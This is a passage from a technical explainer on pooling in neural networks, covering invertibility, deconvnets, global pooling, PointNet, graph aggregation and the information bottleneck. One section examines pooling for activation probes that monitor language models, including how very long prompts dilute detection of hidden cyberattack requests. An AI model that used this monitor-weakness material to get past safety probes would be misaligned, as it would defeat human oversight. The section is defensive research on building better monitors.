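where d is the distance between two inputs, ignoring the overall sign. If the best such A is 0.001, two inputs at a distance of 1 might have outputs only 0.001 apart, and an error of that size could lead to the wrong one. Larger pools reduce part of their formula for A by a factor of L. They also make the cones narrower and add filters, which pushes the other way, so the formula doesn't settle whether large pools are worse overall.

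### Where VGG-16 stands

VGG-16's first pooling step outputs 5.3 values per input value, which is above the 4N threshold. The ratio halves at each of the next three pooling steps, to 2.7, 1.3 and 0.67, and the last step outputs one value for every six input values. Once there are fewer outputs than inputs, no continuous layer can be injective over all possible real-valued inputs, though it might still be injective over photographs.

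The theorem doesn't strictly apply even at the first pooling step. VGG-16's filters are trained, so they aren't guaranteed to measure every direction as random filters do. The four activations in a region also come from the same filter at neighbouring positions, so they are far from independent.

ReLU causes another problem when all four responses in a region are negative. The output is then 0, which shows only that they were negative and gives no equation to solve. With independent random filters, this would happen in one region out of 16. Bruna and colleagues exclude ReLU from their theorem because some inputs might activate too few filters to determine x.

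Finally, the theorem covers only one linear map followed by pooling. VGG-16 has two convolutional layers before its first pooling step, with a ReLU between them, and four more blocks after it. The second block halves the number of values, so it can be injective only on the activations that the first block produces. The ratio of 5.3 therefore makes it plausible that little is lost at the first pooling step, but doesn't prove it.

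### Recovering inputs in practice

Even when an input is recoverable in principle, there may be no good way to compute it. Bruna and colleagues tried a simple method, alternating minimization, on pools of two filters. It starts with a guess at the input and computes the filter responses to that guess. It then rescales the responses in each pool to match the recorded output, finds the input that best fits the rescaled responses, and repeats. The method isn't guaranteed to find the original input, and its result depends heavily on the starting guess.

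They therefore also tried building the first guess for each set of outputs from the ten training examples with the most similar outputs. They tested on handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection, each compressed to 100 numbers, and on patches of 16 × 16 pixels from photographs. Their score is the squared cosine of the angle between the true and recovered inputs, so 1 is a perfect recovery up to scale and sign.

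With the informed start, the method recovered the digits exactly from 130 pooled values and reached 0.97 on the patches from 330. PhaseLift, an established phase-retrieval algorithm without access to training examples, scored 0.48 and 0.39. These comparisons used pools that output the root of the sum of squares, because PhaseLift doesn't handle maxima. In the experiments that included max pooling, it was about as hard to undo as the other kinds of pooling. When both the starting points and the filters were random, a ReLU before pooling made recovery easier. Bruna and colleagues warn that a different algorithm might change these findings.

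Both successful reconstructions used only about 1.3 pooled values per input number, fewer than any of the theorems require. The training examples compensated for the shortfall by providing information about what digits and patches usually look like. Using such an image prior is legitimate if the aim is to recover the picture, but part of the reconstruction then comes from the prior rather than the pooled values.

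### Putting activations back in place

A more direct way to undo pooling is to record the switches during the forward pass. Zeiler and Fergus (2013) did this in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. Their deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, shows what pattern in an image excited a particular unit. They run the image through the classifier, store every switch, and set all activations in the chosen layer to zero except that unit's. Then they work back to the pixels one layer at a time. At each pooling step they "unpool" by returning each value to its recorded position and filling the rest of the region with zeros. They apply a ReLU and then the classifier's filters, flipped vertically and horizontally.

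For the 4 × 4 feature map in the previous section, the pooled values were 5, 4, 0 and 7. Unpooling them with the recorded switches gives the map on the left. The map on the right is the result without the switches, if every value goes to the top-left corner of its region:

```
0  0 | 0  0        5  0 | 4  0
5  0 | 0  4        0  0 | 0  0
-----+-----        -----+-----
0  0 | 0  0        0  0 | 7  0
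0  0 | 7  0        0  0 | 0  0
```

Neither map contains the dropped values, but the one on the left has every surviving activation in the right place.

Zeiler and Fergus's well-known pictures show units in the second layer responding to corners and units in the fifth to whole objects such as keyboards and dogs. One fifth-layer unit responded to the grass in the background of several otherwise dissimilar photographs. Zeiler and Fergus point out that the switches are specific to the input image, so each picture resembles a piece of that image. This effect can be large. In *Stochastic Pooling for Regularization of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2013), a deconvnet recovered many of an image's edges from a network with max pooling, but no discernible structure from one with average pooling, which has no switches to record.

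### Autoencoders that pass on the switches

A deconvnet reuses the classifier's filters. An autoencoder instead trains a decoder to rebuild the input from an encoder's output, which should give better pictures. Zhao, Mathieu and colleagues (2015), in *Stacked What-Where Auto-encoders*, built one that splits each pooling step's result into a "what", the largest activation, and a "where", the switch that records its position. The encoder passes the "what" to its next layer and the "where" directly to the matching unpooling step in the decoder.

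They tested the importance of the switches on MNIST, using two convolutional layers and one pooling step with regions 2, 4, 8 or 16 positions wide. For comparison, another decoder copied each pooled value to every position in its region. Judged by eye, without error figures, the digits were clearly sharper with the switches. The switches also help more in larger regions, because a switch can carry 2 bits in a 2 × 2 region but 8 bits in a 16 × 16 one, which has 256 positions.

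MNIST is also an easy case, since its pixels are nearly all black or white. A decoder can draw a digit quite well by putting a 1 wherever a switch points, whatever the pooled value was. *A Deep Convolutional Auto-Encoder with Pooling* (Turchenko, Chalmers and Luczak, 2017) describes an autoencoder that reduces each digit to a code of two numbers. Passing the switches to the decoder cut the reconstruction loss on test digits from about 15.4 to about 1.15, which made the pictures nearly perfect. But the code got much worse. A small classifier given only the two numbers misclassified 41.5% of digits, against 13.9% for the autoencoder without switches.

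The reason is that the decoder had little need for the code. The two pooling steps produce 4,320 switches per digit. At 2 bits each they take up 1,080 bytes, while the original picture takes 784 and the code 8. (Turchenko and colleagues put the switches at over 4,600 bytes, because they count each one as an address in the whole feature map.)

In *Augmenting Supervised Neural Networks with Unsupervised Objectives for Large-scale Image Classification*, Zhang, Lee and Lee (2016) applied the idea to full-sized photographs. They attached a mirror-image decoder to VGG-16's last pooling step and trained it to rebuild ImageNet pictures, leaving VGG-16's own weights unchanged. The decoder recovered the shapes in detail when it used the known switches from the forward pass, but it produced blurry pictures when it used fixed switches, which send each value to the same position in its region for every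 image.

Their error figures cover only the decoders with known switches:

| Training with known switches | Reconstruction loss | Typical error per colour value |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder only, VGG-16 fixed | 513.4 | 0.058 |
| Decoder and VGG-16 together | 462.2 | 0.055 |
| Together, also penalizing errors at intermediate layers | 493.0 | 0.057 |

The typical errors are root mean squares on a scale from 0 to 1, calculated on the assumption that the reported loss is the sum of squared errors over all 150,528 colour values, as in the training objective. An error of 0.058 is about 15 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. There is no matching figure for fixed switches, so the size of the gap is unknown.

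Zhang and colleagues also reconstructed images from every layer of AlexNet, an older classifier, including its 1,000 class scores, and the results looked almost perfect. They concluded that the networks preserve nearly all the information in the image except for the positions that max pooling removes.

Training VGG-16 to support reconstruction as well as classification reduced its single-crop classification error from 29.05% to 27.39% with known switches and to 27.54% with fixed ones. The type of switch made little difference to the gain. Keeping more information about the input evidently didn't interfere with classification here.

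### Pictures from the switches alone

The problem with the conclusion about preserved information is that the switches themselves can carry so much of it. VGG-16's five pooling steps produce 1,530,368 switches. At 2 bits each, that is about 3.1 million bits, two and a half times the size of the uncompressed picture. Neighbouring switches are partly predictable from each other, so they carry less information than that, but they could still easily encode a picture.

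de La Roche Saint Andre, Rieger and colleagues, in *Tunnel Effect in CNNs*, tested this by removing the activations altogether. Their encoder had three blocks, each with two convolutional layers and a pooling step. Between the encoder and the decoder they placed a layer that outputs the same constants for every image, so that only the switches could get through. They trained the decoder on photographs of 128 × 128 pixels, using both encoders with random weights and encoders that they had first trained to classify.

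| Filters in each block | Switch capacity, bits per colour value | Error, random encoder | Error, trained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.75 | 0.1464 | 0.1545 |
| 16 | 3.5 | 0.1210 | 0.1156 |
| 32 | 7 | 0.0922 | 0.0950 |
| 64 | 14 | 0.0744 | – |

The errors are again root mean squares on a scale from 0 to 1. An uncompressed picture has 8 bits per colour value, and the same calculation for VGG-16's switches gives 20. With few filters, the edges came out well but the colours were dull. With 64 filters per block, the pictures were good, even though the encoder was untrained and the decoder received no activations. Training the encoder to classify made the reconstruction worse in five of the six designs tested with and without this training.

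de La Roche Saint Andre and colleagues object directly to the conclusion drawn from VGG-16 and AlexNet, and the objection is a good one. If switches from random filters are enough to rebuild a photograph, a near-perfect picture from AlexNet's class scores and its switches says very little about the class scores.

### Gradients carry positions too

Methods that don't explicitly use switches can have the same problem. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) points out that a deconvnet does almost the same calculation as passing a gradient back through the classifier. At a pooling step, the gradient goes only to the selected activation, so any method that uses the gradient also uses the switch. At a ReLU, the gradient goes only to activations above zero, which reveals a second pattern, the ReLU mask. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) introduced guided backpropagation, which uses this mask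 and also removes negative values from the gradient on the way back. It produces sharp images even in a network without max pooling, because the mask takes the place of the switches.

In *Salient deconvolutional networks*, Mahendran and Vedaldi tested how much such pictures depend on the unit they are supposed to explain. They ran a photograph of a house through AlexNet and kept its switches and masks. Then they replaced the most active unit with a random one, or with a random mixture of all the units in the layer. The pictures barely changed, particularly when they started from deep layers. In another test, they sent each pooled value to the centre of its region, but kept the ReLU masks and removed negative values on the way back. The object was still clearly recognizable. This suggested that removing negative values matters more than the switches, while the masks make the picture much sharper.

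Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explain why this happens even with random filters. Among a large number of random filters, each one that responds positively to an image patch points at least slightly in the direction of the patch. The other components of these filters are random and cancel out when the filters are added together, so the sum looks like the patch. Guided backpropagation does roughly this at every position, which rebuilds the image.

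A deconvnet without max pooling doesn't use the masks, so it adds up filters whether or not they responded, which produces noise. With max pooling, the switches lead back mostly to positive activations, so they serve the same purpose as the masks. An experiment supported this explanation. In a random network with 256 filters, a deconvnet turned a photograph of a tabby cat into noise, but adding one max-pooling layer made the cat recognizable. In a VGG-16 with random weights, both methods reproduced the cat in finer detail than in the trained network.

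VGG-16's pooled values may still hold a great deal about the picture. After the first pooling step, where they outnumber the inputs by five to one, they may even determine the missing positions. A reconstruction that uses switches, masks or gradients from the forward pass can't show this, because that extra information can produce a picture by itself. A fair test gives the decoder only the activations, as the later experiments on the penultimate layer do. By that standard, the blurry picture from fixed switches is the informative result for VGG-16's last pooling step. It gives a lower bound on what the pooled values contain, since a better decoder might recover more.

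## Pooling over a whole image, text or set

VGG-16 never pools over more than a 2 × 2 square at a time, and its last feature maps still have 49 positions each. Many later classifiers, including ResNet, go much further just before the class scores. Global pooling treats each whole feature map as a single pooling region, which leaves one number per map:

- global max pooling: p_c = max A_c(i, j), taken over all positions (i, j);
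- global average pooling: g_c = (1/HW) Σ A_c(i, j), summed over all positions.

Here A_c is feature map c, with H rows and W columns. The last block of ResNet-50 outputs 2,048 maps of 7 × 7, or 100,352 activations, and global average pooling turns them into the 2,048 numbers of the penultimate layer. Scoring 1,000 classes from these numbers takes about 2 million weights, while scoring them from the full maps would take about 100 million.

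The 4 × 4 feature map used earlier has a global maximum of 7 and a global average of 31/16, or about 1.94. Shuffling its sixteen activations changes neither number. Global max pooling also discards each map's switch, which can carry up to 5.6 bits for a 7 × 7 map. The pooled numbers don't record how the maps line up, so Hinton's objection about the arrangement of parts applies to the whole picture. Experiments give conflicting results on whether position information is lost, although these omissions suggest that it is.

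### What global pooling removed from shifted digits

Nash, Kushman and Williams (2019), in *Inverting Supervised Representations with Autoregressive Neural Density Models*, compared networks with and without global max pooling. They used affNIST, a set of MNIST digits randomly shifted, rotated and stretched on a 40 × 40 pixel canvas. Their basic classifier has two convolutional layers, each followed by a ReLU and max pooling, then a fully connected layer of 256 activations and a linear layer that outputs the logits. Another version adds global max pooling after the convolutional layers, so the fully connected layer receives only 32 numbers, one per feature map. They also trained a network with only fully connected layers.

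To measure how much information the 256 activations contain about the picture, they trained a generative model, PixelCNN++, to predict the picture from those activations. The model goes through the pixels from left to right and top to bottom, and for each one it outputs a probability for every possible value, given the activations T and the earlier pixels. The product of the probabilities it gives to the true values is q(x|T), its probability for the whole picture x. Training minimizes the loss, −log q(x|T).

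No predictor can have an average penalty below H(X|T), the uncertainty about the picture that really remains. The penalty on test pictures therefore gives a lower bound on mutual information:

I(X;T) ≥ H(X) − average of −log q(x|T).

In the earlier squaring example, X² keeps 1 of the 2 bits in X. A generative model that gives each sign a probability of ½ has an average penalty of 1 bit, so the bound is 2 − 1 = 1 bit, which is exact. A worse model that gives the positive sign a probability of ¾ has an average penalty of 1.21 bits, which lowers the bound to 0.79 bits. The layer is the same in both cases, so a low bound can mean either that the layer lost information or that the generative model is poor.

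H(X) is the same for all three networks, so Nash and colleagues reported only the second term, in nats (about 1.44 bits each).

| Network | Accuracy | Bound without H(X), in nats | Digit's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98.7% | −699.55 | kept |
| Convolutional, with global max pooling | 98.9% | −704.01 | lost |
| Fully connected | 95.0% | −715.17 | kept |

On this estimate, global max pooling discarded about 4.5 nats, or 6.4 bits. That is enough information to specify one of 86 equally likely positions, roughly a 9 × 9 grid, so the lost information could all be about position.

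The last column is based on images that Nash and colleagues sampled from the generative model, pixel by pixel, for fixed activations. For the network with global pooling, the digit's position varied between samples, but its style and rotation stayed the same. They also trained an ordinary decoder to minimize squared error, but it produced only a blur for this network. Such a decoder minimizes its error by averaging over all the places where the digit might be, so its output can't show that the style survived.

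The figure of 4.5 nats is much less certain than the samples. It is the difference between two lower bounds, each of which falls short of the true mutual information by an unknown amount, so the true difference could be larger or smaller. If the generative model made the bound fall 5 nats further short for the network with global pooling, that network would have lost nothing. The penalties are around 700 nats, so an error of less than 1% would be enough. The measurement also comes one layer after the pooling, in networks that learned different filters.

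These networks certainly lose some information about position, however. They don't pad their feature maps. If their ordinary pooling regions are the usual 2 × 2, shifting a digit by two pixels moves its responses without changing their values, as long as the digit stays clear of the edge. The 32 maxima then stay the same.

The fully connected network kept the position even though its bound is 11 nats below that of the network with global pooling. It evidently lost more of everything else, including information it needed to classify the digits. The basic convolutional network also kept the position in its 256 activations, which surprised Nash and colleagues. They suggest that the final linear layer then has to learn to ignore the position, which may explain the slightly lower accuracy, though the gap is only 0.2 points. They also used the method to compare layers and to follow a network through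 training.

### Position can survive in which maps respond

Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) found in *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* that position information can pass through global average pooling intact. They placed a small photograph in one cell of a black grid and trained a ResNet-18 to identify the cell. The last convolutional layer had one feature map per cell, and they used the average of each map directly as the score for its cell. The network identified the right cell every time on 3 × 3, 5 × 5 and 7 × 7 grids.

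The average of a single map doesn't show where its activations were, but the network can learn one map that responds only to objects in the top left, another that responds only to objects in the centre, and so on. This is possible even though a filter applies the same weights everywhere, because most networks pad their feature maps with a border of zeros, which filters can detect and use as a reference point.

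A row of five positions is enough to show how. Let the map o be 1 at the object's position and 0 elsewhere.

1. One filter ignores its input and outputs a constant, which gives the map 1, 1, 1, 1, 1.
2. In the next layer, a filter subtracts from each value its left neighbour. The first value's neighbour is a zero from the padding, so the result is 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, a map e that marks the left edge.
3. A third layer computes ReLU(o + e − 1), which is 1 only if the object is in the first position.

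The global maximum of the last map is 1 if the object is at the far left and 0 if it is elsewhere. More layers can move the edge mark to the right, one place at a time, until every position has its own map. Padding other than zeros can also serve as the reference, since Islam and colleagues' networks also reached 100% with padding that mirrored or repeated the edge values.

Islam and colleagues tested whether the order of the maps carries the position by training other networks with the pooled numbers randomly shuffled before the final linear layer. Accuracy at naming the cell fell to 78.8% on the 3 × 3 grid, 37.8% on 5 × 5 and 21.4% on 7 × 7. When the task was to name the object instead, shuffling reduced accuracy less, from 82.6% to 73.6% on the smallest grid. They conclude that position depends on the order of the maps and that the object's class largely does not. The conclusion about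 class is doubtful for ordinary networks, because these networks were trained with the shuffle and so had to learn a representation of the class that survives it.

A network can keep position information without being trained to do so. Islam and colleagues also took a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, left its weights unchanged, and fitted only a linear readout, which still recovered the cell from the pooled activations. Some networks also use this information. In a network that labels every pixel of a street scene, they found the feature maps whose averages changed most when they flipped the picture left to right. Setting the top 500 of the 2,048 maps to zero reduced the network's score, which measures the overlap between predicted and true regions, from 74.0% to 64.7%. Setting 500 random maps to zero reduced it only to 70.5%.

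These findings are compatible with the loss of position on affNIST. ResNet-18 pads its maps and has many layers, so its last filters can respond to an object and a distant image edge together. Nash and colleagues' network has two convolutional layers and no padding to mark the edge. With 2 × 2 pooling, an activation in its last maps depends on at most 16 × 16 pixels. Global pooling removes the position within each map, but the network can still retain information about position if the earlier filters detect it.

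Training can also make a network discard information about position. Islam and colleagues added a penalty for differences between the pooled activations of two shifted crops of the same picture. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, the share of pictures to which the network gave the same label after a random shift rose from 70.1% to 85.6%, while accuracy stayed at 72.6%. On ImageNet, the share rose by less than a percentage point.

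### Pooling over a set of points

A classifier must ignore the order of the elements in some inputs. For example, a laser scanner produces a point cloud, which is a list of points on the surfaces around it, and the order of the list has no meaning. *PointNet* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2016) passes every point through the same small network, which turns its three coordinates into K numbers. It then takes the maximum of each number over all the points and feeds the K maxima to a classifier.

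They proved that at most K of the points, the critical points that supply the maxima, determine the result. Removing any other point does not change the result, nor does adding a point whose K numbers are all at or below the current maxima. For example, if K = 4 and the small network turns a two-dimensional point (x, y) into x, −x, y and −y, the four maxima give the right, left, top and bottom edges of the smallest upright rectangle around the points. For the points (3, 2), (0, 1), (1, 4), (2, 0) and (2, 2), the first four are critical. Moving the last point within the rectangle, removing it, or adding more points inside would not change the maxima.

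In the real network, K is 1,024 and each shape also has 1,024 points, so the theorem alone doesn't guarantee that any point is superfluous, but in practice many are. The critical points form a sort of skeleton of the object in the paper's pictures. When Qi and colleagues deleted half the points at random, accuracy at recognizing 40 kinds of object fell by only 3.8 percentage points. In a similar test, the accuracy of a network that works on a grid of small cubes fell from 86.3% to 46.0%.

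Max pooling was also the most accurate choice, at 87.1%, against 83.8% for average pooling and 83.0% for a weighted average with learned weights. This is probably because the number of points on a surface depends on the sampling and is a poor guide to what the object is. If one side of a chair has more points than the other, the average changes but the maximum hardly does.

If K, the number of values computed for each point, is large enough, the maxima can describe a shape to any desired accuracy. In the worst case, each maximum could show whether a particular small cube of space contains a point. But the maxima can't show how many identical points there are, however large K is.

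### Why a maximum cannot count

Other problems depend on counts. In a graph neural network, each node, such as an atom in a molecule, pools the features of its neighbours. A carbon atom at the end of a simple chain has three hydrogen neighbours and one carbon neighbour, while one in the middle has two of each. Max pooling preserves only the fact that both elements are present, so it produces the same output for both atoms.

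*How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (2018) compares the sum, the mean and the maximum on multisets, which are sets that can contain the same element more than once. Suppose that element a has the features (1, 0) and b has (0, 1):

| Multiset | Sum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b} | (1, 1) | (½, ½) | (1, 1) |
| {a, a, b} | (2, 1) | (⅔, ⅓) | (1, 1) |
| {a, a, b, b} | (2, 2) | (½, ½) | (1, 1) |

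The maximum keeps only which elements occur. The mean also keeps their proportions, but not the total number, and the sum keeps the count of each element. Changing the features can't make the maximum register repeats, because a second copy of an element has the same features as the first and so never raises the maximum.

Different multisets can have the same sum unless their elements are encoded suitably. For example, {1, 3} and {2, 2} both add up to 4. If every multiset has fewer than ten elements, one solution is to encode the first kind of element as 0.1, the second as 0.01 and so on. The multiset {a, a, b} then adds up to 0.21, where each digit is the count of one kind of element. *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* proves that such an encoding always exists if the possible elements can be listed one by one and the multisets have a limited size. For elements that can be any real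 number, *Stochastic Aggregation in Graph Neural Networks* (2021) cites a proof that no single way of pooling is injective. The network also has to learn the encoding, so a sum in a trained network may still lose information.

Image classifiers have the same limits. If a feature map responds equally strongly to every wheel, its global maximum is the same for a bicycle and a lorry. The map's global average roughly doubles when the number of wheels doubles, but it also rises when the wheels are larger, because they cover more positions.

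### The strongest phrase in a text

Some text classifiers also use global max pooling. *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification* (Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg, 2018) studies a design that represents each word as a list of 50 numbers. Filters slide along the text and score every phrase of two, three or four words. The network keeps each filter's highest score, applies a ReLU, and computes the class scores as weighted sums of the results. The selected phrases play the same role as PointNet's critical points. There are at most as many of them as filters, and the other phrases have no effect on the label.

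Even some of the selected phrases have no real effect. Every filter must select a phrase, even when none in the text fits it well. Jacovi and colleagues call these poor matches accidental selections. To find them, they looked for a threshold for each filter above which the network predicted the filter's preferred class at least 75% of the time. They then set pooled values below the threshold to zero. On short movie reviews, this removed about 44% of the values, and accuracy rose slightly.

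The pooled value doesn't identify the phrase that produced it, either. In a network trained on product reviews, one filter responded strongly to "still working perfect", "works as good" and "still holding strong", though each phrase activated different parts of the filter. The later layers receive only a single number from the filter, so they can't use it to tell the phrases apart.

Meaningless phrases can also get high scores. Another filter's highest-scoring phrase in real reviews was "poorly designed junk", which scored 7.31. Choosing the highest-scoring word for each position separately gives "poorly displaying landfill", which scores 10.28. On average, the best real phrases scored 30% below the best possible ones. Training doesn't correct this because these meaningless phrases hardly ever occur, but if one did, it would score higher than every real phrase in the text.

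### Pooling a language model's activations over tokens

A similar choice arises for researchers who monitor language models. A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each layer computes a list of activations for every token. A probe is a small model trained to read a property from these activations, such as whether the user is asking for help with a crime. A linear probe gives token j the score s_j = w·x_j, where x_j is the token's activations and w is a list of learned weights. To judge the whole text, it has to combine the scores:

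- the mean, (1/n) Σ s_j for a text of n tokens;
- the maximum, max s_j;
- attention, Σ a_j s_j, where the weights a_j add up to 1 and the probe learns which tokens deserve a high weight;
- the last token's score, s_n, which relies on the language model to have gathered the relevant information there.

Suppose that 20 tokens reveal a harmful request and score 5 each, while the others score 0 on average. In a text of 50 tokens, the mean is 2. In a text of 900,000 tokens, it is 0.0001. Lowering the threshold wouldn't solve the problem, because the scores of ordinary tokens vary. If they have a standard deviation of 1 and are independent, the signal is about 14 times the random variation of the mean in the short text, but only about a tenth of it in the long text.

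The maximum is at least 5 in both texts, so the length doesn't hide the request. But suppose an ordinary token has a 1 in 100,000 chance of scoring above 4 by accident. A harmless text of 50 tokens then has a 0.05% chance of containing such a score, while one of 900,000 tokens is almost certain to. Boureau and colleagues showed the same problem in their model when max pooling covers too many positions.

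Experiments on short texts mostly favour averages. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to recognize conversations in which the model's answer could lead to serious harm, using texts of at most about 4,000 tokens. Pooling by attention, by the mean or by an average weighted by the scores themselves worked best, and using only the last token worked poorly. The maximum came close to the best methods only on a set of medical dialogues. McKenzie and colleagues think that the stakes of a conversation usually depend on its whole context, but that a few specific words may have been enough in the medical set.

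Dilution can matter even in short texts. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, found that 53% of the tokens in their training texts for the same property were formatting markers identical in every example. They excluded these markers from the pooling because including them weakened the signal. They also compared last-token, mean and attention pooling on three behaviours, and the best choice depended on the behaviour and the data.

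Other comparisons from 2026 don't produce a general winner either:

- Agarwal (2026), in *PoolBench*, tested 19 ways of pooling on 17 properties of texts, mostly 300 to 500 tokens long. The score was the chance that a probe ranks a random text with the property above a random text without it. The best method, a hierarchical one, averaged 0.780, and the last token 0.764. The gap was larger, at 0.04 to 0.11, on properties of medium difficulty.
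- *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found the maximum worse than the last token in every case. This comparison put the maximum at a disadvantage, because the probe learned its weights from last tokens and then applied them to all the others. A variant with weights learned from averaged activations was never better than the last token, however.
- *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) applied the maximum to each activation separately, before the probe. This worked best for detecting social and governance topics in texts, while the last token worked best for environmental ones.

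Text length matters much more in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* by Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026). They trained probes only on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, then tested them on very long prompts in which harmless computer code surrounded a request. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| Pooling | Attacks missed in long prompts | False alarms on harmless long prompts |
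|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Maximum of a moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Sum of several maxima (MultiMax) | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| MultiMax with 20 maxima | 0.0% | 82.14% |
| Maximum over windows of 10 tokens, with attention inside each | 3.03% | 1.23% |

The mean almost never raised an alarm, which explains both of its figures. Attention also failed, although it can learn to favour the relevant tokens. Its weights have to add up to 1, so a large number of slightly weighted tokens can outweigh a few important ones. If each of 20 relevant tokens gets 148 times the weight of an ordinary token, together they receive 99% of the weight in a text of 50 tokens, but only 0.3% in a text of 900,000. (Kramár and colleagues describe the attention probe's weakness as false alarms, but their results show missed attacks.)

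MultiMax, their own design, gives each token several scores, takes the maximum of each score across the text, and adds these maxima together. It missed very few attacks, but the version with 20 maxima flagged most harmless prompts, probably because each maximum tends to rise with the length of the text and the sum adds these increases together.

The windows are a compromise between an average and a maximum. The probe averages the scores in each run of 10 consecutive tokens, then takes the highest average. With equal weights, a single stray score of 5 among zeros gives an average of 0.5, while 10 relevant tokens in a row, each scoring 5, give 5. The protection against stray scores is incomplete because the attention weights in each window can favour the stray token. Kramár and colleagues chose this design for further experiments, and their findings informed the probes that Google now uses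 on Gemini. Ordinary attention also worked once they included long prompts in the training, but this required 22 times the resources. It missed 1.34% of attacks and had 1.17% false alarms.

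## The information bottleneck: do trained networks compress their input?

Pooling discards information by design. According to the information-bottleneck theory of deep learning, training also makes networks discard information about their inputs, even in layers with no pooling, and this is why they do well on inputs they haven't seen before. The theory set off a long dispute, partly about how networks behave and partly about whether anyone had measured the right quantity.

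### What the objective rewards

Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek introduced the information bottleneck in 1999 as a general method for summarizing data. Given an input X and a label Y, it looks for the representation T of X that minimizes

I(X;T) − β I(T;Y).

The first term is the number of bits that T keeps about the input, which should be small. The second is the number of bits that T keeps about the label, which should be large. The positive number β sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020) explain in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* that raising β shifts the balance from compression towards detail.

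Suppose there are four equally likely pictures: a sharp cat, a blurred cat, a blurred dog and a sharp dog. People always label the sharp pictures correctly but mislabel the blurred ones 20% of the time. The last three columns show the objective for four possible representations, and lower is better.

| What T records | I(X;T) | I(T;Y) | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
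| Sharp or blurred | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cat or dog | 1 | 0.53 | 0.5 | −1.7 | −9.6 |
| The exact picture | 2 | 0.64 | 1.4 | −1.2 | −10.8 |

When β is 1, information about the label is worth so little that the best choice is to record nothing. When β is 5, the best choice is to record the animal and drop the sharpness. Sharpness does help a little in predicting the label, because it shows how far to trust the animal, but the extra 0.11 bits only justify the cost once β is above about 9.3. Recording the sharpness alone is never worthwhile. (T can also be partly random, which allows solutions between these.)

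### From an objective to a claim about layers

In *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015) applied the information bottleneck to neural networks by treating each layer's output as a compressed representation T. The data processing inequality implies that later layers can't recover information about the label that an earlier layer loses. They therefore proposed that each layer should keep as much information as possible about the label and as little as possible about the previous layer.

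Tishby and Zaslavsky base their argument for compression on the limited number of training examples. A network's n training examples give only an estimate of how informative T is about the label. The possible error in that estimate grows in proportion to K/√n, where K is the effective number of different states of T, roughly 2^I(X;T). Each extra bit that T keeps about the input doubles K, so keeping the same limit on the error takes four times as many examples. They conclude that "Compression is thus necessary for generalization", where generalization means doing well on new inputs.

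The argument does not justify the word "necessary". The formula only limits the worst-case error. A network that keeps a lot of information about its input has a weak guarantee, but it may still perform well. Tishby and Zaslavsky also had no measurements from trained networks.

### The tanh experiment

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) made the measurements in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, using a network small enough to check on every possible input. The inputs are the 4,096 possible strings of 12 bits, all equally likely, and each label is 0 or 1. The layers have 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 units. The hidden units use tanh rather than ReLU. Tanh is an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between −1 and 1.

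To estimate mutual information, they divided this range into 30 equal bins and replaced each activation with the number of its bin. The input determines the resulting pattern of bins, so I(X;T) is the entropy of the pattern. This entropy is 12 bits if all 4,096 inputs produce different patterns, and 1 bit if half the inputs share one pattern and the other half share another.

They then plotted each layer as a point on a graph called the information plane, with I(X;T) on the horizontal axis and I(T;Y) on the vertical axis. Averaged over 50 networks with different starting weights, the points moved in two phases. The layers first gained information about both the input and the label in a short fitting phase, then lost information about the input in a much longer compression phase.

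The result was striking because nothing in the training procedure requires compression. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the compression to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, which adjusts the weights using a few randomly chosen examples at a time. Early in training, different examples mostly lead to the same adjustments. Later, the differences between these adjustments are larger than what they have in common, so the weights move randomly. They argued that this random movement erases irrelevant details of the input, and that the erasure explains why deep networks generalize.

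### Tanh saturates and ReLU does not

In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019; first appeared in 2018) repeated the experiment with the original code and found the same two phases. They then replaced tanh with ReLU and used 100 bins between the smallest and largest activations. The ReLU network also generalized well, but the information about the input rose throughout training in every ReLU layer. In larger networks trained on MNIST, the tanh layers also compressed their input, while the ReLU layers did not.

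A single unit is enough to show why. It multiplies its input, drawn from a standard normal distribution, by a weight w and then applies tanh or ReLU. Saxe and colleagues used 30 bins for the tanh unit, but four bins of width 0.5 show the same effect. The table below uses those four bins for tanh and, for ReLU, as many bins of the same width as are needed to cover the unit's outputs.

| Weight w | tanh, binned information in bits | ReLU, binned information in bits |
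|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 1.98 | 1.44 |
| 10 | 1.26 | 3.56 |
| 100 | 1.04 | 5.33 |

When the weight is small, all the tanh outputs are near zero and fall into the two middle bins. A weight of 1 spreads them over all four. At a weight of 100, the unit is saturated. Nearly every output is close to −1 or 1, so the bin shows little more than the sign of the input. Networks usually start with small weights that grow during training, so a tanh unit moves down this column and its binned information rises and then falls. ReLU has no upper limit, so its positive outputs spread over more and more bins as the weight grows.

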